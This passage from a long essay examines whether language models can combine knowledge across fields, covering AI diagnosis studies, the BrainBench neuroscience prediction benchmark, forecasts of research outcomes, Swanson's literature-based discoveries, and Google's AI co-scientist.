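The panel again added less than the model did. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal's cases, about four points below the full system, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The panel helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its accuracy from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

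In one of the journal's cases, a patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth from bleeding gums. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese column about the study, describes how GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. The panel connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

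Both versions used the same model, so GPT-5 presumably knew what scurvy looks like but failed to use that knowledge. The two-hop experiments found the same kind of failure with much simpler facts. The case is weaker evidence that a model can combine what different people know, because plenty of individual doctors know that a poor diet after stomach surgery can cause vitamin deficiencies. The panel connected clues about one patient, and a single well-read doctor could have done the same.

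The savings may also depend on the panel. In the 2025 results, o3 without the panel spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors. Similarly, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), a summary of a different study, reports that the tests and referrals models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices.

### Doctors who pool their answers

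Several doctors can diagnose a case more accurately than one, even if they never confer. The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) is an online platform where doctors and medical students solve cases whose diagnosis is already known. Each submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and researchers can later combine these lists into one.

Suppose we combine doctors' ranked lists of diagnoses by giving one point for each first place and half a point for each second place. One doctor ranks lymphoma first, another tuberculosis and a third lung cancer, but all three rank sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis wins with 1.5 points to the others' one point each, although no doctor thought it was the most likely. But this method can't produce a diagnosis that none of the doctors listed, because it would get no points.

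*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis was among the top three. Individual doctors were correct in 62.5% of cases, and the pooled answers of nine doctors were correct in 85.6%. Pairs of doctors also did better than individuals. Individual specialists scored 66.3% on cases in their own field, while pairs of non-specialists scored 77.7% on such cases.

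On these cases, a simple count of non-specialists' answers beat sending each patient to one suitable specialist, so the routed ceiling is not necessarily the best that separate doctors can do. The likely reason is that correct answers tend to agree while mistakes vary, which also let a model outscore 100 simulated experts.

Pooling diagnoses is difficult in practice, partly because doctors describe the same disease in different words. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* used a standard medical vocabulary to match the terms automatically. On 1,333 Human Dx cases, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. Pooling also takes time. *Evaluation of a Health Information Technology–Enabled Collective Intelligence Platform to Improve Diagnosis*, a clinical trial protocol, allowed up to 80 hours to collect opinions on a patient from at least five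 clinicians.

Pooling models' answers also improves accuracy. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models averaged 59% accuracy on 200 Human Dx cases, and combinations of three averaged 75%.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models, across 2,133 Human Dx cases. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, so each could supply a correct answer that the other had missed.

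Adding doctors helped, so these models either lacked some of what the doctors knew or did not use it reliably. The models were from an earlier generation than GPT-5, and a stronger model would leave the doctors less to correct. The Human Dx cases are also easier than the journal's, judging by how often doctors working alone solve them. The right answer may be too rare to win a vote on cases that four in five doctors get wrong.

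### Specialists who confer

The members of a pooled group never communicate, so the group is not a team in the sense that defines the team ceiling. A neurologist who has ruled out nerve disease can't prompt a surgeon to mention the patient's gastric bypass, and nobody can ask a colleague what an odd test result means.

Hospitals combine specialties in tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss individual cancer patients. A fair comparison would give a model and a board the same patients and judge both against evidence neither produced, such as later tissue findings or patient outcomes. Scoring the model by how often it agrees with the board would not work, because the board would score 100% by definition.

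The journal's cases have a similar flaw. Their correct answers are the diagnoses that the hospital doctors eventually reached, often with several specialists involved. Those doctors would score close to 100%, but only because the journal publishes cases that ended in a diagnosis, so we can't tell from them how often such teams fail.

Neither version of Microsoft's study included a group of specialists who conferred, and the Human Dx studies combined answers from people working separately. Published comparisons between a model and a conferring team, judged against an independent standard of correctness, are hard to find. The best accuracy such a team can reach in diagnosis therefore remains unmeasured, and it could be above or below 83%. Microsoft's own definition of "medical superintelligence", as Сизов reports it, requires a system to surpass the strongest health systems that humans now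 run, so beating a generalist with a textbook is an early step.

### Real patients

In the spring of 2026, a study compared an OpenAI model with doctors using the records of real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With 76 cases, that is a difference of about nine patients. The model worked only from text and played no part in their care. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital group, told Michigan Public (2026) that the model was "quite accurate", but that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect clinical practice, where outcomes are subtler.

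The lead shrinks when doctors use the software. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which help from language models improved accuracy only slightly. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The simulations tested models working alone, whereas a doctor who receives advice still has to decide whether to believe it, so these results do not contradict the simulations.

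*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that an AI system helped doctors correct many mistakes, but that they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one. The system helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one in 100,000 people, which doctors diagnosed least accurately on their own. Breadth should matter most for these diseases, because few doctors ever see a case.

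Combining independent judgements from doctors and AI may work better than showing doctors the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed several experiments and found that combining them gave higher accuracy. In one of the experiments, 21 endoscopists classified growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first without the AI's opinion and at least two weeks later with it. Combining independent judgements, like using the mixed groups on Human Dx, preserves the differences between human and machine mistakes, which tend to disappear when doctors see the AI's advice.

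Tests of conversational systems with real patients have begun, with doctors still in charge. In October 2026 Google published a study in *The Lancet* in which its system AMIE talked to patients during urgent visits while doctors supervised live. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. Patients will receive their usual care, which according to Сизов includes a specialist's opinion, and those who agree will also consult the system. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This would be the first comparison to include specialists, but when the system and the doctors disagree, only the patient's later outcome can show which was right.

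## Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

Reinforcement learning may explain part of the models' success in examinations and diagnosis. BrainBench, a test of predictions about neuroscience experiments, comes closer to measuring what imitation alone can do. Most of the models tested were base models, and the correct answer to each question was an experiment's actual result, whatever experts would have expected.

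### A real abstract and a false one

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a false version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the results. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", then adjust the other sentences so that the abstract still made sense. Test-takers had to pick the real version, so guessing would score 50%.

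Fifteen models, with about 7 billion to 180 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%. The 171 neuroscientists, who had ten years' experience on average, scored 63.4%. Every model beat the human average in all five subfields. Nine of the models were base models, and the other six were versions of these tuned for conversation. The tuned versions scored about three points lower than the originals, so the tuning can't explain the models' lead.

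Beating the average of many experts is easier than beating the best individual or a system that routes each question to the most suitable specialist. Each neuroscientist judged at most six of the 200 abstracts, too few to identify the best individual. To approximate routing, the researchers counted only answers from people whose self-rated expertise was in the top fifth for each abstract, which raised accuracy to just 66.2%. But the preprint, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), shows that this top fifth started at a rating of only about 50 out of 100, so someone who had spent years on the exact question might have done much better.

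A vote among several neuroscientists might also have done better. If each had an independent 63.4% chance of being right on every abstract, a majority of five would be right 74% of the time and a majority of eleven 82%, about the same as the models. Neuroscientists share training and assumptions, so a real vote would probably help less. The study did not let the experts confer, so we don't know how well a team could do.

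### How a surprise score becomes a choice

The models did not have to write an answer. The researchers gave each model both abstracts separately and measured how surprising it found the text, using a score called perplexity:

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of words or word fragments in abstract X, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one given the text before it. The expression inside the brackets is the cross-entropy, the average penalty from imitation training. The model's choice is the abstract with the lower perplexity.

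Suppose an abstract consisted only of the words "stimulation improved recall", and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.16, or about 1.84. In the false version, "stimulation impaired recall", the model gives "impaired" a probability of 0.1 and the other two words the same probabilities. The product falls to 0.04 and the perplexity rises to about 2.92, so the model's choice is "improved".

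The words before the first change add the same amount of surprise to both versions of an abstract. The words after it can add different amounts even when they are identical, because the model's predictions for them depend on the change. In some abstracts, the false version was less surprising to the model at the first changed word but more surprising by the end.

The gap between the two perplexities also measures a model's confidence. The models were right more often when the gap was wider, just as the neuroscientists were right more often when they felt sure.

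To check whether the models were identifying false abstracts by awkward wording, the researchers showed them only the sentences containing the altered results. Any awkward wording would still have been visible, but accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using the background and methods of the particular study to judge its results. They could also have used the full text to spot contradictions between an altered result and the rest of the abstract, but neuroscientists had reviewed the questions to remove such mistakes.

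### Whether the models had seen the answers

If a real abstract had been in a model's training data, the model would predict its words more accurately, which would lower the abstract's perplexity. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. A passage that is hard to compress but has low perplexity was probably in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

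This check would probably miss an article that appeared only once in a model's training text. For models whose training text is known, scientific articles in that text looked much the same as articles outside it. The dates are more convincing, because the training text for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, before any of the abstracts came out. Early drafts of some papers may have been online by then, but the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

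The models may still have learned what neuroscientists tend to publish, which can differ from what is true. Some published results fail when other researchers repeat the experiment, and journals are less willing to publish experiments that find no effect. BrainBench rewards a model for predicting the published result even if that result is wrong.

### One field or many

The large models were trained on far more than neuroscience, so their lead might have come from knowledge of other fields. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) tested a model without that advantage, a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) trained only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. Its training text was less than a thousandth the size of Llama 2's.

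The model scored 63%, almost the same as the neuroscientists. A version with 774 million parameters reached 72%, according to the preprint. The training text excluded preprints and the BrainBench abstracts, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

| Who or what answered | Training text | BrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists with the highest self-rated expertise | | 66.2% |
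| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Neuroscience only | 63% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | General web text, then neuroscience | 63.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Neuroscience only | 72% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | General | 70.5% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | General, selected for quality | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 larger models | General or scientific | 81.4% |

A model can evidently outscore the average expert without breadth across fields, by pooling many papers within one field. The neuroscience collection contained 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles. Someone reading ten articles a day would need almost 34 years for the full articles alone. Independent errors partly cancel across that many papers, as they did among the simulated experts.

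Neuroscience ranges from molecules to behaviour, so the small model still combined specialisms that few people master together. But it was not trained on tax law, astronomy or most of the other subjects that give a general model its breadth.

The first step in training is to split text into fragments, and the standard program for this breaks many technical terms into uninformative pieces. With that program, the small model did better when it trained on general web text before neuroscience than when it trained on neuroscience alone. Once Luo, Sun and Love built a program that kept more neuroscience terms whole, the difference shrank to half a point, even though there was about seven times as much web text as neuroscience text.

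The larger general models still scored about nine points higher than the best neuroscience-only model. The reason is less clear, because they had more parameters as well as broader training data. TinyLlama was larger than the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and was trained on a wider range of text, yet scored slightly lower, while Phi-3 did as well as models many times its size. Further training on neuroscience also raised the score of Mistral 7B, one of the 15 models, by three points. Model size and the relevance and quality of the training text all seem to matter. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers could keep the model the same size and add text from a neighbouring field such as psychology. Luo, Sun and Love proposed this experiment but left it for later.

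A model can pool knowledge within a field without reading the way a scientist does. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with every character in reverse order, so a study's results came before its methods. These models did as well as those trained on ordinary text, and the largest again beat the experts. The models need a record of which results tend to accompany which methods, and reversing the text preserves that record.

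The models also missed some of what experts knew. Abstracts that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined the two groups' answers on 100 further questions that GPT-4 had written. The combined answers were more accurate than either group's alone, even though the models clearly outperformed the experts.

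The models' lead on BrainBench is not clear evidence of synthesis, because they may have averaged similar findings rather than joined complementary ones. A model can predict that a drug impairs memory by following the majority if fifty earlier papers report it, but it has to join findings if one paper links the drug to a receptor and another links the receptor to memory. Nobody has traced the earlier papers that bear on each question, as Abreu and colleagues could do in their fictional world, so we can't tell which the models did.

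### Predicting results in other fields

Later studies made similar comparisons in other fields, often with models that relied on more than imitation. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Existing models did no better than chance, even when they could search for related papers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and kept the search tool, limited to papers from before the model's cut-off date. The resulting system was right 77% of the time on newer ideas.

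On 45 harder pairs about language models, this system got 29 right. The majority answer of five experts was right on only 22, so voting does not always make a group of specialists accurate. Choosing the best of the five experts for each research topic after seeing the scores gives 27 correct answers. This method approximates the routed ceiling, and the system beat it by only two questions.

The fine-tuning used no reward but trained the model directly on which idea had won, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary imitation than BrainBench, where the models were not trained on the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compared such fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after fine-tuning to give the winner directly, and 71.35% after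 reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions after written reasoning. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. The main test covered the same years as the training examples, so it was less of a forecast than the test by Wen and colleagues.

Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help on BrainBench, because a prediction depends on many weak signals rather than a chain of deductions. The results elsewhere are mixed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 48% when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, but newer models seem to benefit. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict how 288 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores, then ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 35% of the variation at its lowest reasoning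 setting and 49% at its highest. It predicted the right direction of change 82% of the time but, like the other models, underestimated large changes. The study had no human forecasters.

Models have much less of a lead in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) collected 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology and gave each question to people who worked in that subfield. The experts got about 20% right, while 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% without web search. These experts' own work was closer to the questions than that of many of BrainBench's experts, which may be one reason they kept up. Many of the questions also asked for a number or a written prediction, so test-takers had no options to compare.

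The experts were much better at judging which of their predictions would be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of stated confidence. On BrainBench, models had been more accurate when they were more confident, but Luo and colleagues calculated that confidence from perplexity and warn that asking models for it may give less reliable answers.

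Models' stated uncertainty has been more useful in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models' 80% prediction intervals contained the result about 80% of the time. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra, without search tools, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. That baseline is easy to beat, and the study did not include human forecasters.

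Some predictions of social experiments rely on imitating the participants rather than the scientists, so the useful breadth is knowledge of many kinds of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, though questions involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder.

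### Recognising a result and proposing an experiment

Choosing between two results is easier than deciding which experiment to run. BrainBench supplies the question, the method and two possible results, one of which is correct. Accuracy on SciPredict generally fell as the questions provided less help, from multiple choice to written predictions to numerical ones.

A model can score well on paired results and be only modestly good at finding promising experiments. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible experiments would work, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. It would approve 4 of the 5 good experiments and 19 of the 95 bad ones, so only about 17% of the experiments it approved would work. That is more than three times the 5% success rate of picking at random, and could save a laboratory a lot of money.

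Models can already do some of this sorting. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, under a simple statistical model, the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest delivers about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, including AI-generated ideas. Both systems judged ideas that something else had produced, whereas proposing a new hypothesis means searching among questions nobody has asked yet.

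A laboratory that used a model to run only the experiments likely to succeed would also miss some discoveries. Luo and colleagues point out that a confidently predicted result may be only a small advance, while one that contradicts the model may expose an error in the literature. BrainBench doesn't measure how often a laboratory would miss such discoveries, because all its questions come from experiments that scientists chose to run and journals chose to publish.

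## Connections between medical literatures nobody had read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a circulatory disease without running an experiment or seeing a patient. He had read two sets of medical articles that did not cite each other. Each set contained half of the argument for the treatment, and nobody had published the whole. Few human discoveries are such clear examples of synthesis, because the printed record shows what each group of researchers knew and when someone combined it.

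### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. A few articles had reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search program, describes how Swanson then looked for articles on these properties of blood that never mentioned Raynaud's. He found that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible, and concluded that it might help Raynaud's patients.

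Anyone who knew both facts could have drawn that conclusion. A Raynaud's specialist and a fish-oil researcher might have reached it by talking to each other, so Swanson did not exceed the team ceiling. He still went beyond what either of them knew alone because he had read the work of both, and this didn't require better reasoning than theirs.

Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on patients. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which oil. They cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood flow took to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 minutes to 46.5.

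Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. At the six- or twelve-week visit, cooling no longer caused an attack in 5 of the 11 such patients taking fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial as support for his approach. However, the trial was small, and its abstract does not mention him. The investigators said they tried fish oil because its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may have had the idea independently. If so, the trial would still support the hypothesis, but the connection would have been less hidden than the citations suggested.

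### The A-B-C method

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge" because the pieces are in print but nobody has put them together. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) looked for pairs of literatures that were complementary, meaning that together they implied something that neither implied alone. The pairs also had to be "noninteractive", meaning that neither literature cited the other and other articles rarely or never cited them together. Somebody could still have made the connection privately, and Swanson and Smalheiser claim only that nobody had printed it.

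In the simplest pattern, one literature reports that A affects B, another that B affects C, and the hypothesis is that A affects C. Here A is fish oil, B is blood thickness and C is Raynaud's disease. The two-hop questions given to language models have the same structure, but they specify which links to follow. Someone who starts with only a disease has to find both the intermediate finding and the treatment.

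The pattern produces suggestions that still need testing. Aspirin lowers body temperature and infections raise it, but aspirin does not cure an infection, because the fever is a result of the infection, not its cause. Swanson and Smalheiser say they aim to draw attention to an association worth investigating, not to prove it.

They wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of the searching. The user collects the titles of articles about A and about C from MEDLINE, a medical database that held 8 million records in 1996. Arrowsmith lists every word that appears in both sets of titles, except about 5,000 that people had marked as unhelpful. It displays the titles that share each remaining word, and the user decides whether the word indicates a real connection. If the user starts with only a disease, another part of the program suggests candidates for A.

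Bekhuis (2006) notes in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. Even so, he and Smalheiser wrote that recognising a meaningful association takes a high level of subject expertise. This kind of synthesis requires a reader who can follow the arguments in both literatures, but not superhuman reasoning. A language model that performs near a specialist's level in many fields should be able to follow the arguments in far more pairs of literatures than any person could.

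By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven examples, and not all of them pointed to cures. Some evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, protects against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an indirect connection suggesting that it might make patients' mental difficulties worse. In another example, they noticed that several substances known to promote sleep also stimulate enzymes called phospholipases, and they proposed experiments to find out whether the enzymes help regulate sleep.

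### Magnesium and a forgotten article

Swanson's second well-known case, from 1988, linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections instead of one or two. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine attacks. Another was epilepsy, which is associated with migraine and which researchers had studied in magnesium-deficient rats. Eleven weak connections make a stronger case than one if they do not all rest on the same evidence.

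Swanson and Smalheiser, who had publicised the possible link between magnesium and migraine, counted more than 12 research groups that later reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or an improvement in patients who took supplements. They counted favourable reports and did not weigh them against any trials that found no benefit.

Somebody had already published the conclusion, though. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 article in German by H. Vosgerau, who injected ten migraine patients with a magnesium compound and reported that it ended their attacks quickly and consistently. Only two articles cited Vosgerau in the next 15 years. An earlier claim took up six sentences in a book on the pharmacology of magnesium.

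Swanson had discussed these reports in 1988, and his article seems to have revived interest in them. Over the following ten years, about 57 articles cited Vosgerau or one of two other early papers on magnesium and migraine, and all but two also cited Swanson. He guesses that researchers had ignored Vosgerau because in 1973 they knew too little about how magnesium could affect migraine. The eleven connections gave them reasons to take the treatment seriously.

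Knowledge can go undiscovered because nobody has combined the findings that point to it, or because almost nobody has noticed the article that states it. According to Swanson, nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's before he did, whereas the magnesium treatment for migraine was already in print and almost nobody had noticed it. A model that found a forgotten article like Vosgerau's might help patients just as much, but it would have retrieved an answer without combining anything. Disputes about whether an AI system has made a discovery are often about which of these it did.

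### Five hundred billion pairs

If reading two literatures together is enough, the obvious plan is to read all of them together. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Among n findings, the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1)/2

A million findings make about 500 billion pairs. Someone who spent one second on each pair would need almost 16,000 years, and doubling the number of findings would quadruple the work.

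Specialists examine very few of these pairs. Suppose the million findings are divided equally among 1,000 specialties, and the specialists in each have compared every pair of findings within it. Together they have covered about 500 million pairs, or 0.1% of the total. Swanson and Smalheiser argue that specialties split as they grow, so each stays about the same size. If each specialty contains s of the literature's n findings, the share of pairs that fall within a specialty is (s − 1)/(n − 1), which shrinks as the literature grows. They call the growing number of unnoticed links a "connection explosion".

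Looking only for treatments narrows the search but still leaves too many pairs to check. Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in the standard index of medical subjects, which makes more than 300 million pairs. He also searched the literature from 1965 to 1987 for 846 pairs, nearly all of them chosen at random, and found no article for 789 of them (93%). Such gaps are normal, so a researcher can infer almost nothing from one about whether a useful connection exists.

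Computers can rank candidate connections, but the good ones do not necessarily come first. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a test that ranked subjects by how many links they shared with a given condition. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's disease, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. Ranking by a statistical measure of association put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included connections that researchers already knew, so the two would have ranked higher among new ideas, but a reader would still have had to go through a great many others to reach them.

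Choosing the most plausible candidates does not solve the problem either. In an essay published by the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues point out that if the steroid dexamethasone helps people with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too, which is likely to be true but would occur to any specialist. Hypotheses further from existing knowledge are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that researchers had published using such methods in more than three decades, some of which had been confirmed by experiments.

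A language model makes the reading much cheaper. If it writes 1,000 words about each of the 500 billion pairs, at one dollar per million words, the search would cost $500 million, which a large company could afford. But if one pair in a million is worth testing in a laboratory and the model classifies 99.9% of pairs correctly, it would select nearly all of the 500,000 good pairs along with about 500 million bad ones. Only one selected pair in a thousand would be worth testing, and a laboratory test costs far more than generating 1,000 words.

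### Why had models found nothing?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models, which he said had memorised nearly everything people have written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure. The shared symptom in his example corresponds to Swanson's B.

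*Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the exchange. Its author had answered in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but "we just haven't asked them". The post calls that answer "less clear today" and says that Patel had heard no good answers.

The history of Arrowsmith gives the answer some support. Smalheiser and colleagues report that biomedical researchers made little use of such programs, even though several were free, and that medical training does not teach students to search systematically for new hypotheses. People who had not used a program designed for the purpose might not have asked a chatbot either. But a person who asks whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's has already done the hardest part by choosing the pair. Without a way to choose, they would have to ask about billions of combinations. A model that knew both facts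 might also fail to connect them, as models did in the two-hop experiments when they could not write out the middle step.

Researchers could test models on connections that were confirmed only after the models' training data ended. Bekhuis had suggested such a test for the earlier programs, which designers usually evaluated by whether they could rediscover Swanson's findings about fish oil and magnesium. That evaluation would be useless for a language model, because its training text probably describes both findings.

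A program trained only on text had already made useful predictions in another field before Patel asked his question. Smalheiser and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used millions of materials-science publications to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. By comparing the lists, the program could recommend materials for converting heat into electricity long before researchers discovered that use for them. This search was much narrower than the one Patel had in mind, because the researchers had already chosen the application and only needed to rank the materials.

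Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* suggests that models lack two things human researchers have. First, a trained model is frozen, so it can't learn from what it has just worked out. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who made a major discovery. Second, a model does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, whereas people's minds wander, and ideas about subjects they haven't considered for years come to them unexpectedly.

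Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to supply this background thinking. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts. One model looks for a non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a testable hypothesis. Another model scores the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where it can later pair them with other facts. The loop can then combine three facts in two rounds if two of them produce something interesting together.

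Gwern relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent. That is true of puns, one of his examples, but medical hypotheses can be easier to invent than to judge. Writing "fish oil might help people with Raynaud's" takes a few seconds, while testing it took 32 patients and 17 weeks. A critic that only reads can reject nonsense, but it can't tell which of many plausible treatments will work.

Gwern guesses that the loop could also make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and doubts that many customers would pay that much for an occasional insight. Each successful idea adds to the work, since a new item in a store of a million creates a million new pairs. He expects developers to run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results. Rivals would find it hard to copy these insights by questioning the models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

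Swanson's work supports Gwern's point about searching more than it supports his point about memory. Arrowsmith didn't learn from one search to the next, but it could still show its users promising connections. Its users could learn, however, so this doesn't show that a system without memory could manage the whole process.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI model* that models had not connected unrelated facts to produce new knowledge partly because they resemble obedient students. They fill the gaps between things people already know. Wolf recalls being an excellent student and then, to his surprise, a mediocre researcher who could rarely invent anything that was not already in a book. He thinks breakthroughs come from people who question what everyone else believes, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun.

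This explains the lack of an AI Copernicus better than the lack of an AI Swanson. The fish-oil hypothesis filled a gap between two known results and did not require anyone to abandon a belief. Wolf himself says that connecting unrelated areas of mathematics to open a new one might count as a breakthrough of the highest kind. Another of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had regarded as a bacterial immune system until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal challenged an assumption about what CRISPR was for, but it also brought knowledge from one field to a problem in another.

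### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a system that searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, by Gottweis and colleagues, describes how it runs several copies of the language model Gemini 2.0 in different roles. Some copies propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others combine or improve those that rank highest in a tournament of simulated debates. The design is similar to Gwern's loop, except that a scientist sets the goal. This greatly reduces the number of pairs to consider, but it leaves a person to decide which question is worth asking.

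The best-known test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of viruses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years investigating how one family of these pieces got into many different species. A virus that infects bacteria typically carries its DNA in a head and uses its tail to attach to particular kinds of bacteria. Penadés's group had found that this family makes its own heads and takes tails from various viruses, which lets it enter different species. The group gave co-scientist the problem before publishing that result, and two days later the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched it.

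Much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 article by the group reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses, and co-scientist received an article on the discovery of this family of DNA as background. The remaining step was to realise that tails from different viruses would let the DNA enter different species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

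By that account, co-scientist did achieve synthesis, though the pieces it combined were much closer together than the literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's. The people who framed the question already knew the answer, so their choice of background material could have unintentionally guided the system. Penadés's group had also already done the confirming experiments, so the case shows that the system could reach a correct hypothesis, but not that it led anyone to a new result.

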